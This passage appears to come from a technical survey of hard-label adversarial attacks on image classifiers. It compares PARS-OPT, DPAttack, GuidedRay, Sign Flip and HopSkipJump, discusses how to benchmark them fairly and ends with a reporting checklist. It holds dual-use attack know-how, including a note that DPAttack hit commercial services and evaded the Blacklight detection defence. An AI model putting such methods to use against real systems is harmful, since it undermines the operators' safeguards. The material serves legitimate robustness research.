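where C is again the value for random probes alone. If a is 0.3 and the attack uses 200 probes on a 32×32 colour image, the typical cosine is 0.20 for Sign-OPT, 0.21 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.36 for Prior-OPT. On a 299×299 image, the three values are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. Prior-Sign-OPT does poorly because it gives a good direction no more weight than a random one. On the smaller image, it even falls behind Sign-OPT once a exceeds about 0.61.

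PARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, adds the surrogate's directions to ARS-OPT. It measures the slope along each direction, adds the results to both updates, and adjusts ζ according to how much of the gradient the directions seem to capture. The next table gives mean ℓ2 distortions from the same tests as before. Every attack except ARS-OPT used two surrogates. These were Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for attacks on Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT, a transformer, for attacks on the Swin Transformer.

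| Model, goal and queries | ARS-OPT (no surrogate) | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT | PARS-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 | 46.60 | 37.10 | 13.42 | 9.91 |
| Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | 9.30 | 4.20 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | 12.69 | 10.77 | 17.98 | 12.32 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted, 2,000 | 41.91 | 43.06 | 17.98 | 12.73 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted, 10,000 | 7.21 | 6.33 | 4.90 | 3.23 |
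| Swin Transformer, targeted, 20,000 | 6.96 | 17.94 | 18.33 | 6.90 |

Surrogates help most in short untargeted attacks, where PARS-OPT cuts ARS-OPT's distortion by more than two-thirds. They hardly help in long targeted attacks, where PARS-OPT ends with almost the same distortion as ARS-OPT, and Prior-OPT ends with higher distortion than even Sign-OPT on Inception-v4. ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate, has lower distortions in both targeted rows than any attack in this table.

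The choice of surrogate also matters. In Ma and colleagues' untargeted tests at 10,000 queries, a ResNet-50 surrogate cut the distortion on a ResNet-101 from 4.75 with Sign-OPT to 2.16 with Prior-OPT. Against a ViT, the same surrogate raised the distortion from 4.57 to 5.20. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate lowered it to 3.61, probably because ConViT is closer in design to the target. Adding more surrogates brought diminishing returns on the ResNet-101, where three reduced the distortion to 1.65 and five to 1.61.

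A surrogate can also supply the starting direction. When Ma and colleagues ran Prior-OPT against Inception-v4, starting from a PGD attack on the surrogate reduced the distortion at 2,000 queries from 18.1 to 12.2. By 10,000 queries, however, this version had slightly higher distortion than the ordinary one (4.5 against 4.0).

In Xu and colleagues' tests on CLIP, a tester without surrogates would have missed many images that could be attacked successfully. At 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 78.8% of images and Prior-OPT on 73.4%. Without surrogates, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% and Sign-OPT on 19.4%. The comparison doesn't include ARS-OPT-S.

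### DPAttack: a better start for very small budgets

RayS and ADBA both start with a direction that has a plus sign for every entry, a choice that uses no knowledge of the image or of neural networks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) presents DPAttack, which replaces this starting direction and changes how the search divides the image. DPAttack needs no surrogate model.

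DPAttack builds a starting direction by splitting the image into small blocks, for example 8×8 pixels, and describing each block as a mixture of wave patterns. It measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block, then draws random noise with the same variation. It converts this noise back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each value. These steps use no queries, but DPAttack later uses some to choose the block size and to compare this direction with one made from coloured squares.

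The reasoning is that networks are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural images. The paper's measurements only partly support this. For brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 on a ViT but 0.03 on a ResNet-50, though both models are much more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

The starting directions themselves did well on the ResNet-50. The table gives the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary along each one.

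| Starting direction | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 0.518 | 0.533 |
| ADBA | 0.354 | 0.339 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 |
| Picture from another class | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| Alternating blocks of plus and minus signs | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| DPAttack's frequency-based direction | 0.078 | 0.069 |

DPAttack's median starting distance is about a fifth of ADBA's. Simple alternating blocks have almost the same median as DPAttack, so a regular pattern of signs seems to account for much of the improvement. Using the image's own statistics mainly helps on the harder images, which raise the mean distance.

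The second change is to the blocks that the search flips. RayS cuts the image into equal parts, so one block can contain entries that should move in opposite directions, whose effects partly cancel. In the eight-pixel example, flipping pixels 7 and 8 together helped one and harmed the other. DPAttack instead treats each run of equal signs in its starting direction as one unit. On an ImageNet photograph, this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units, depending on the block size, instead of about 150,000 entries. The reduction helps if entries in the same run should usually move together.

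The paper also proves that RayS's result approaches the sign pattern of the true gradient if its errors in choosing blocks stay small. FGSM, a weak white-box attack, steps along the same pattern, so RayS matches it in the limit. The guarantee is uninformative once the accumulated errors are large, and an attacker can't measure those errors from labels.

DPAttack is designed for budgets below 100 queries, where a close start matters most. The paper names ADBA as the leading earlier untargeted ℓ∞ attack and reports higher success rates than earlier hard-label attacks, with the clearest gains at low budgets. The tests cover CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CLIP models and commercial services. Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspicious similarities between successive queries, also failed to detect the attack.

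### GuidedRay: finding a first direction in targeted attacks

A fixed starting pattern helps little when the attacker needs one particular label. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) adapts RayS to targeted ℓ∞ attacks, using pictures from the target class but no surrogate. Simply taking the signs of the difference between such a picture and the original image would discard the sizes of the changes, so the resulting ray would no longer pass through the picture and might never enter the target class.

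The paper measures how often the ray still reaches the boundary, using 5,000 images from each data set and checking 200 distances along each ray.

| Data set and model | Picture from the target class | Picture from another class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 38.7% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 11.9% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 10.1% | 0.5% |

On ImageNet, an attempt to find a usable direction is about 20 times as likely to succeed with a target picture, but nine out of ten attempts still fail. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 22 of them for a 90% chance of finding one usable direction. Slight variations of the same picture are far from independent, so GuidedRay generates varied candidates from one or more target pictures. It tests each candidate with a single query and passes the first one that works to RayS's block search. One query checks only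 one distance, so the test can miss a ray that enters the target class at another distance, but a binary search on every candidate would quickly use up a small query budget.

The paper compares GuidedRay with five other decision-based attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, at budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries. GuidedRay had the highest success rate on every data set at every budget. Without the new starting method, RayS's search didn't consistently beat existing targeted attacks, so the improvement depends on finding a good first direction.

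## Choosing settings so that two attacks are compared fairly

The same attack can score very differently in two papers. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump succeeded on 96.1% of ImageNet photographs in tests by Weilun Chen and colleagues, but on only 19.9% in Chen and Gu's tests of RayS. The second test had a looser distortion limit (0.05 instead of 0.031) but a smaller budget (10,000 queries instead of 20,000). The smaller budget can't explain the gap, because half of the successes in the first test came within 2,883 queries. Something else in the setup must have differed.

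### Norm and starting point

Many attacks have separate ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions, and running one version but measuring distance in the other norm makes the attack look worse than it is. For example, Weilun Chen and colleagues reported a 55.5% success rate for the boundary attack on ResNet-50 in their ℓ∞ tests, even though the attack was minimising ℓ2 distance.

That figure is still useful as a check. Chen and colleagues report that the boundary attack's median ℓ∞ distortion on a ResNet-50 was 0.030 after 20,000 queries, so slightly more than half of its results met a limit of 0.031. The two papers' results are close, which suggests that both papers measured distances on the same pixel scale and ran the boundary attack in much the same way.

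Chen and colleagues gave all three attacks the same kind of starting point in every test, whereas Weilun Chen and colleagues mention a shared starting point only for their targeted tests. When choosing target labels for CIFAR-10, Weilun Chen and colleagues always took the next label in the list, while Chen and colleagues drew one at random.

Some initialization methods use far more queries than others, and Sign-OPT's can take 1,500. If a paper leaves these queries out of its count, a result reported at 4,000 queries may have taken 5,500. If it includes them, Sign-OPT may not finish initializing within a budget of 1,000.

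Giving every attack the same start removes this difference, but it also hides the advantage of attacks such as DPAttack, whose main contribution is a better start. A tester can report results with a shared start, to compare the searches, and also with each attack's own start, counting the queries used to find it.

### Batch size and the "hyperparameter-free" claim

Chen and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as "hyperparameter-free". This is partly fair, because formulas set the search precision, the probe length and the first step length from the image size and the current distance. But their algorithm takes the initial batch size and the number of iterations as inputs, and growing the batch with √t is also a choice.

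Later work changed these settings and got different results. CGBA starts with 30 probes instead of 100, and Ma, Guo and colleagues found that smaller first batches generally did better in targeted attacks. The default number of iterations also differs between Foolbox and heart-library. HopSkipJump is more accurately described as working without tuning for each data set.

Batch size matters most at the start of an attack. HopSkipJump's batch grows from 100 to 200 by the fourth iteration, when the attack has used about 720 queries on a 224×224 photograph. Sign-OPT uses 200 directions from the beginning. A comparison of the two below 1,000 queries therefore mostly measures their starts and first batches, and is weak evidence of which estimate is better.

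Authors also tend to tune their own attack more carefully than its rivals. The *Sign-OPT* paper chose its 200 directions after trying several values on a small set of examples. Chen and colleagues ran rival attacks with the settings suggested in their public code, and Weilun Chen and colleagues ran rival attacks with the default settings. Tests with supplied settings show what a user would get from the software as it comes. To compare the methods themselves, a tester should give each attack the same number of trial settings on a separate set of images, then fix the best ones before the real test.

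### Search precision and reduced spaces

Binary-search precision has a modest effect on the query count. On a 224×224 photograph, each of HopSkipJump's searches takes 26 queries. Together, the searches use about 16% of a 1,000-query budget but only about 6% of a 20,000-query budget. Stopping each search at a precision of one part in a thousand would take 10 queries instead of 26 and save about 96 of the first 1,000 queries.

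A tester who makes the search less precise must also lengthen the probes. For the final measurement, a precision of one part in a thousand is enough, since an error of that size changes a distortion of 10 by only 0.01.

Dimensionality reduction can have a much larger effect, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a new search method. Weilun Chen and colleagues reported results on ResNet-50 that separate the two. HopSkipJump succeeded on 96.1% of images with a mean of 4,370 queries. Sign Flip succeeded on 96.9% with a mean of 3,193 at full resolution, and on 98.2% with a mean of 2,712 at half the width and height. Sign Flip therefore achieved about 70% of the saving in mean queries without dimensionality reduction.

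The smaller space doesn't always help. On Inception-v3 it raised Sign Flip's mean query count from 3,759 to 4,501, while the success rate barely changed (91.1% at full resolution, 92.1% in the smaller space). A tester who runs a new attack in a smaller space should also run it at full resolution, and should try the smaller space with the attacks it is compared against.

### The query budget

HopSkipJump's lead over the boundary attack depends heavily on how many queries the tester allows. The table gives Chen and colleagues' median ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

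| | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Ratio | 5.0 | 11.1 | 2.1 |

The boundary attack's distortion is about 5 times HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, 11 times at 5,000, and about twice at 20,000. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the boundary attack's distortion falls by a factor of nearly nine. HopSkipJump has much less room to improve because its distortion is already close to the smallest it will reach.

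A ratio of distortions also doesn't measure the saving in queries. In the last column, HopSkipJump is about twice as good by distortion, but it needs less than a quarter as many queries to reach a distortion of 0.27.

The query budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks, so a paper that reports only one budget could make either look better. Chen and colleagues compare the boundary attack with OPT in twelve ℓ2 settings. OPT has the lower median distortion in ten of them at 5,000 queries, but the boundary attack has the lower median in all twelve at 20,000 queries.

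Published success rates and median query counts often allow a rough comparison at a smaller budget. If an attack succeeds on a share s of images, with a median of m queries among those successes, it has succeeded on s/2 of the images by query m. In Weilun Chen and colleagues' targeted tests on ResNet-50, with a limit of 100,000 queries, Sign Flip succeeded on 99.3% of images with a median of 19,380 queries, and HopSkipJump succeeded on 84.5% with a median of 41,205. With a limit of 19,380 queries, Sign Flip would therefore have succeeded on about 50% of images and HopSkipJump on at most about 42%.

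### The distortion threshold

A success rate is hard to interpret without its threshold, and published thresholds vary widely. For ℓ2 attacks on 224×224 photographs, the *Sign-OPT* paper uses 3.0, while Xu and colleagues use 12.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these thresholds allow typical changes of about 2 and 8 brightness steps per entry. For ℓ∞ attacks, Weilun Chen and colleagues allow changes of up to 8 steps per entry, and Chen and Gu allow up to about 13.

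Image size also affects how strict an ℓ∞ limit is. At a limit of 0.031, a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to 12.0 on a 224×224 colour image but only 3.4 on a 64×64 one. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images and found that attacks succeeded less often on the smaller versions. Their geometric explanation is that restricting the attacker to fewer dimensions can lengthen the shortest route to the boundary.

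If the threshold is too generous, nearly every attack succeeds and success rates become uninformative. On ResNet-50, Sign Flip succeeds 98.2% of the time and HopSkipJump 96.1%, but their median query counts are 1,288 and 2,883. Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests for this reason, such as targeted attacks, models trained to resist attacks, and smaller distortion limits. In their tests of attacks that rely on surrogates, harder settings sometimes changed the attacks' relative performance.

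### Which images, and how many

Most of these papers use between 100 and 1,000 images per data set, often with smaller samples for the slowest tests. Zheng and colleagues, however, used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Weilun Chen and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs for untargeted attacks but only 200 for targeted ones, to save time. Chen and colleagues used 100, from ten classes.

If the images are a random sample, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 images, 3.5 with 200, and 1.6 with 1,000. Zheng and colleagues tested this variation by drawing five random sets of 1,000 photographs, one per class. The results barely changed from set to set, and the attacks kept the same order, although results for individual images varied greatly.

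When two attacks are run on the same images, the difference between their success rates depends only on the images where exactly one of them succeeds. Suppose that, of 100 images, only attack A succeeds on 9 and only attack B succeeds on 5. A leads by 4 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is about √14, or 3.7 points, so the result is weak evidence that A is better.

The choice of images may explain another disagreement. Chen and colleagues report median ℓ2 distortions of 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 for HopSkipJump at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries on a ResNet-50. Reza and colleagues, with 1,000 photographs and the same image size, report 13.42, 3.76 and 1.79. Their values are 1.4 times as large at 1,000 queries and 2.1 times as large at 20,000. A difference in pixel scale would multiply every value equally, so it can't be the whole explanation. The images and the trained weights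 are more likely causes. The disagreement doesn't make either paper's ranking wrong, but a new attack with a median distortion of 1.2 at 20,000 queries would beat HopSkipJump only if compared with the figures from Reza and colleagues.

### A sixfold gap for the boundary attack

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues report a median ℓ2 distortion of 2.71 for the boundary attack after 20,000 queries. The *Sign-OPT* paper reports 17.40 after 30,000 queries, in a column labelled as an average, although more queries should have produced a smaller distortion. Both papers also tested OPT, and comparing the results for OPT and the boundary attack across data sets narrows down the cause of the discrepancy.

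| Data set and attack | Chen and colleagues, 5,000 queries | *Sign-OPT*, 4,000 queries | Chen and colleagues, 20,000 queries | *Sign-OPT*, largest comparable budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, boundary attack | 5.45 | 4.24 | 1.50 | 2.13 (14,000) |
| MNIST, OPT | 3.76 | 3.65 | 2.07 | 1.76 (14,000) |
| CIFAR-10, boundary attack | 2.34 | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.78 (12,000) |
| CIFAR-10, OPT | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.33 (12,000) |
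| ImageNet, boundary attack | 31.95 | 209.63 | 2.71 | 17.40 (30,000) |
| ImageNet, OPT | 13.91 | 83.85 | 5.26 | 16.77 (30,000) |

The papers broadly agree on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though they used different networks. On ImageNet, at 4,000 to 5,000 queries, the *Sign-OPT* paper's figures are about six times as high for both the boundary attack and OPT. Bad settings for the boundary attack would not have affected OPT, so the main cause is probably something in the ImageNet setup that applied to both.

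The column probably contains medians despite its label, so averaging is probably not the explanation, although a few difficult images can raise a mean far above the median. In its text, *Sign-OPT* names median distortion as its main metric and describes one of the table's results as a median. The success rates also suggest medians. In all 39 entries, the reported distortion is below the threshold exactly when at least half of the attacks succeeded, which must be true of medians but often isn't true of means.

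Pixel scale is a more promising explanation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical ℓ2 distance between a 224×224 colour picture and uniform random noise is between 112, if the picture is plain grey, and 224, if every pixel is pure black or white. A median of 209.63 would therefore mean that most of the photographs consisted almost entirely of black and white pixels, and that after 4,000 queries the attack was no closer to them than random noise is.

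Many image networks take standardised inputs, made by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Distances measured after this step are about 4.4 times as large. Divided by 4.4, the 30,000-query results become 3.9 for the boundary attack and 3.8 for OPT, much closer to the 2.71 and 5.26 that Chen and colleagues report at 20,000 queries.

The white-box results support the same conclusion. The *Sign-OPT* paper reports 1.51 for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, while Chen and colleagues report 0.96 for the targeted version. Targeted attacks are harder and should normally need a larger change.

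A tester can check the scale in the public code for both papers by printing the smallest and largest values in the arrays that enter the distance calculation. Other differences may account for what remains:

- The images. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from ten classes, while the *Sign-OPT* paper sampled from the whole validation set. A tester can run both attacks on both kinds of sample.
- The number of images. The *Sign-OPT* paper describes samples of 100, but gives the boundary attack success rates such as 16.6% and 41.6%, which 100 images can't produce. Those results must cover a different number of images, or the authors calculated them in another way.
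- The software version. The *Sign-OPT* paper used Foolbox's boundary attack, whose defaults have changed over time. A tester can rerun an old version, but only after finding out which one the authors used.
- The starting image. Random noise can start an attack at very different distances, and recovering the exact starts would require the random seeds or the saved images.

If every attack in the *Sign-OPT* table used the same scale, the table's ranking still holds. But the distortions would not be comparable with those in other papers, and the success threshold of 3.0 would be only about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

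### Why Sign-OPT matches HopSkipJump in one paper and trails it in another

The *Sign-OPT* paper found its attack comparable with HopSkipJump in ℓ2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In Weilun Chen and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests on ResNet-50, Sign-OPT succeeded much less often than HopSkipJump. The table gives the success rates from the ℓ∞ tests, which used untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 20,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.031.

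| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack (original version) | 55.5% | 45.3% |
| Evolutionary attack (original version) | 65.7% | 59.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 96.1% | 19.4% |
| Sign Flip | 98.2% | 92.1% |

The comparisons differ in norm, data, network, budget and measure of success, but the norm probably matters most. Sign-OPT's query-heavy start doesn't explain the result, because using 1,500 queries on it would still leave 18,500, enough for up to 86 iterations. Sign-OPT was also weak in ℓ∞ in other tests. Chen and Gu measured a 36.0% success rate on ResNet-50 at their looser limit, and Zheng and colleagues found that its distortion remained high even after many queries.

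In Ma and colleagues' later ImageNet tests, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump usually performed fairly similarly in ℓ2. The two original results are therefore compatible, and neither is a reliable guide to the ranking in the other norm. Default settings may have widened the ℓ∞ gap, but measuring by how much would require tuning Sign-OPT for that norm.

On Inception-v3, HopSkipJump's success rate falls to 19.4%, below even those of the two attacks that weren't designed for ℓ∞. In the targeted tests, it falls from 84.5% on ResNet-50 to zero on Inception-v3. Weilun Chen and colleagues don't explain these drops.

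Rounding is one possible cause of the low success rate. Inception-v3 usually takes 299×299 images, and at that size HopSkipJump's default probes may be too short to register in 32-bit arithmetic. A tester can check for this by recording the share of probes in each batch that change the label. If whole batches return the same label, the attack is getting no information about the boundary, and the low success rate reflects a failed run.

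### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers calculate mean and median query counts over successful attacks only. This favours an attack that succeeds on a few easy images and fails on the rest. In Weilun Chen and colleagues' targeted tests on Inception-v3, the evolutionary attack averaged 18,164 queries, about half of Sign Flip's 36,681. But the evolutionary attack succeeded on only 4.3% of images, compared with 95.8% for Sign Flip.

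Weilun Chen and colleagues corrected for this by averaging Sign Flip's queries over only the images on which the evolutionary attack had succeeded. On those images, Sign Flip averaged 6,657 queries, 63% fewer than the evolutionary attack. In the original averages, Sign Flip had appeared to need more queries than the evolutionary attack.

The averages were even more misleading on a model defended with Thermometer Encoding, which converts pixel values into coarse codes. Sign Flip averaged 7,024 queries, about 25 times the boundary attack's 286, but it succeeded on 92.3% of images and the boundary attack on only 11.0%. On the images where the boundary attack succeeded, Sign Flip averaged 208 queries.

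Matching images works well for two attacks, but with several attacks, each pair has a different set of shared successes. Another option is to count every failure as having used the whole budget. For the Inception-v3 example, where the budget was 100,000 queries, this gives

evolutionary attack: 0.043 × 18,164 + 0.957 × 100,000 ≈ 96,500

Sign Flip: 0.958 × 36,681 + 0.042 × 100,000 ≈ 39,300.

These averages rank the attacks correctly, but they depend on the budget. Zheng and colleagues use a simpler correction when comparing the difficulty of different models, dividing the mean by the success rate. Here that gives about 422,000 for the evolutionary attack and 38,300 for Sign Flip. A plot of success rate against queries is better than any of these single numbers because it includes every image and shows the result at every budget.

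Zheng and colleagues found images on which every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries, and their plots suggest that these images lie far from the decision boundary. Leaving failures out of a comparison therefore removes the hardest images, and it removes more of them for a weaker attack.

### What the independent comparisons controlled

Zheng and colleagues removed several of these differences in *BlackboxBench* by rewriting the attacks to fit one common program. Every label-only attack goes through the same four stages: choosing a starting point, querying, generating a change and deciding whether to accept it. The attacks are also tested on the same images and models. The benchmark covers both norms and both goals, and includes 630 evaluations of label-only attacks.

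The surrogate-based CISA had the best overall results in all four combinations of norm and goal on ResNet-50. RayS led the random-search attacks in both targeted and untargeted tests. The benchmark includes attacks published up to 2023, so it doesn't show how newer ones such as TtBA, ARS-OPT or DPAttack compare.

Even in this benchmark, the attacks differ in two ways that affect the comparison. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks in both norms, including some designed for only one, so a low score in the other norm may be weak evidence about the original method. They also ranked CISA, which uses a surrogate, alongside attacks that had none. CISA's lead shows that a surrogate can be very useful, but not whether CISA would beat another attack with access to the same one.

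Suya and colleagues show how much giving only one attack access to surrogate models can distort a comparison, using attacks that rely on a model's scores. An earlier paper had claimed that ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates, improved on Square Attack, which doesn't. In their rerun, ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries and Square Attack 2,317. They then used the same four surrogates to make adversarial examples, tried those first, and ran Square Attack only on the images where they failed. This combination averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

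The same test would be easy to run for label-only attacks that use surrogates. A tester could first submit the surrogate's adversarial examples, then run a standard label-only attack on the images on which these fail. If the new attack doesn't beat this combination, its advantage may come mainly from having the surrogate.

Suya and colleagues also recommend reporting computing time. In their tests of attacks that work only on surrogates, one method was slightly behind another after the same number of iterations, but it ran nearly twice as fast and was ahead after the same amount of time. For attacks that query the target, they suggest reporting local running time alongside the usual query count. Two attacks with equal query counts can take very different amounts of time if one computes surrogate gradients or has to wait for each label before choosing its next query.

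### A checklist for reporting a comparison

A paper that compares two hard-label attacks should let a reader answer these questions:

1. Which norm does each attack minimise, and which norm does the paper measure?
2. What range do the pixel values have when the software calculates distances, and what is the image size? A result for a standard white-box attack on the same images helps readers detect a difference in scale.
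3. How does each attack start, how does the tester choose target labels, and does the query count include the start?
4. Which software version and settings did each attack use, and how many settings did the authors try for their own attack and for each rival?
5. Does any attack use a reduced search space or a surrogate? If so, how do the rivals perform with the same help, and how does the new attack perform without it?
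6. What are the results at several budgets, including one large enough for the curves to flatten?
7. What are the success rates at more than one distortion threshold, and do any attacks come so close to 100% that the test can't separate them?
8. How many images did the tester use, how did they choose them, and on how many did only one of the two attacks succeed?
9. Are the distortions means or medians, and do the query averages include failures?
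10. Do the rivals roughly reproduce their own published results under the original settings? If not, the authors should find the cause before claiming an improvement.
11. How long did each attack take to run, and on what hardware?

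## Deeper, larger and defended models: where the savings shrink

Papers usually compare attacks on a handful of networks, and a tester's own model may be deeper, take larger images or include a defence. Most of the newer attacks assume a smooth decision boundary, and a deeper network could have a rougher one, which would reduce their advantage. But none of the formulas for the accuracy of a normal estimate includes the number of layers, so depth can only matter through the shape of the boundary and its distance from the image.

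Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and its rivals on a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet. They concluded that a label-only attack performs about equally well on both if the training algorithm and data set are the same. Readers can also use their table of median distortions to test whether HopSkipJump's lead over the boundary attack is smaller on the deeper network.

### From 20 layers to 121

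The next table shows the boundary attack's median distortion divided by HopSkipJump's. A ratio of 2 means the boundary attack's median was twice as large.

| Norm, data set and goal | ResNet-20, 5,000 queries | DenseNet-121, 5,000 queries | ResNet-20, 20,000 queries | DenseNet-121, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 11.1 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, targeted | 14.4 | 15.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
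| ℓ2, CIFAR-100, untargeted | 14.0 | 11.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-100, targeted | 8.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 13.1 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10, targeted | 10.3 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-100, untargeted | 12.8 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-100, targeted | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Whether the savings appear to shrink with depth depends on the query budget. The ratio is smaller on the DenseNet in seven of the eight settings at 20,000 queries, but larger in six of the eight at 5,000.

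Rounding accounts for some of these differences but not for the reversal. HopSkipJump's median in the untargeted ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-100 is rounded to 0.002 for the ResNet, so the ratio of 4.0 could be anything from 3.0 to 5.7. At 5,000 queries, five of the differences are too large to come from rounding, and in four of them the ratio is larger on the DenseNet. At 20,000 queries, five are again too large, and in all five the ratio is smaller on the DenseNet.

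The distortions explain the pattern better than depth does. In targeted ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the boundary attack's median distortion at 20,000 queries was 0.59 on the ResNet and 0.35 on the DenseNet, while HopSkipJump's was 0.21 on the ResNet and 0.19 on the DenseNet. HopSkipJump did slightly better on the deeper network, but its lead shrank because the boundary attack improved much more. If two attacks approach the same minimum, the ratio of their distortions falls towards 1 on any network, and by 20,000 queries the boundary attack had come closer to that minimum on the DenseNet than on the ResNet.

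If depth generally reduced HopSkipJump's advantage, its advantage over OPT should also shrink on the DenseNet. At 20,000 queries, the ratio of OPT's distortion to HopSkipJump's is smaller on the DenseNet in four settings and larger in the other four.

The two networks also differ in how their layers connect. A ResNet block adds its input to its output, while a DenseNet layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The data set seems to matter more than either depth or connections. At 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median untargeted ℓ2 distance was 0.13 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.12 for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and 0.06 for the same ResNet design on CIFAR-100.

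### Depth within one family

Ma, Guo and colleagues tested two wide residual networks, WRN-28 with 28 layers and WRN-40 with 40, and PyramidNet-272, a residual network with 272 layers. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 queries.

| Network and goal | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28, targeted | 1.555 | 0.347 | 4.5 |
| WRN-40, targeted | 1.566 | 0.357 | 4.4 |
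| PyramidNet-272, targeted | 3.333 | 0.397 | 8.4 |
| WRN-28, untargeted | 0.832 | 0.232 | 3.6 |
| WRN-40, untargeted | 0.821 | 0.225 | 3.6 |
| PyramidNet-272, untargeted | 1.696 | 0.227 | 7.5 |

Twelve extra layers made almost no difference, and HopSkipJump's lead was about twice as large on PyramidNet-272, the deepest network, as on the other two. PyramidNet-272 differs from a WRN in more than depth, because its designers also used stronger data augmentation and randomly disturbed its layers during training. Still, these results are the opposite of what the claim about depth predicts.

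Sign-OPT is a partial exception. In untargeted attacks, its mean distortion at 1,000 queries was 1.49 on WRN-28 and 3.24 on WRN-40, while HopSkipJump's was near 0.8 on both. By 5,000 queries, Sign-OPT's was about 0.3 on both. In targeted attacks, which started from an image of the target class instead of from random directions, Sign-OPT's mean distortion at 1,000 queries was 5.58 on both networks. The untargeted gap therefore probably comes from how well the random start worked, and it matters only to a tester with a small query budget.

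The Tangent Attack's savings didn't shrink with depth either. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, it reduced HopSkipJump's mean distortion at 10,000 queries by 9% on ResNet-101 and by 15% on SENet-154.

A better test of depth would run the same attacks on ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, all trained in the same way. It would use only images that all five networks classify correctly, because deeper ResNets are usually more accurate and would otherwise be attacked on a different set of images. Comparing the 50-, 101- and 152-layer networks would isolate depth best, because the standard design switches to a different type of block at 50 layers.

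### Sign Flip on four ImageNet networks

Weilun Chen and colleagues compared Sign Flip with HopSkipJump on four ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Untargeted attacks could use up to 20,000 queries and targeted attacks up to 100,000. Each cell gives HopSkipJump's result first and Sign Flip's second. The medians cover successful attacks only.

| Network | Untargeted success | Median untargeted queries | Targeted success |
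|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.3% / 98.7% | 1,554 / 636 | 77.8% / 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% / 98.2% | 2,883 / 1,288 | 84.5% / 99.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.3% / 98.6% | 2,883 / 1,200 | 79.7% / 98.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 19.4% / 92.1% | 2,538 / 2,602 | 0.0% / 95.8% |

On the first three networks, Sign Flip's untargeted success rate is only 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points higher than HopSkipJump's, mostly because HopSkipJump failed on fewer than 4% of the images and left little room for improvement. Sign Flip's median query count, a more informative measure here, was 59% lower on VGG-16, 55% lower on ResNet-50 and 58% lower on DenseNet-121, so the saving barely changed between 16 layers and 121.

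The targeted tests were harder, and Sign Flip led by 21, 15 and 19 points on the same three networks. This lead doesn't change consistently with depth either.

### The Inception-v3 outlier

Sign Flip's 73-point lead on Inception-v3 would largely determine any average over the four networks, so it needs checking against other papers. Two other tests used HopSkipJump for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on both ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

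| Test | ℓ∞ limit and budget | HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilun Chen and colleagues | 0.031, 20,000 queries | 96.1% | 19.4% |
| Chen and Gu | 0.05, 10,000 queries | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.05, 10,000 queries | 12.7% | 21.9% |

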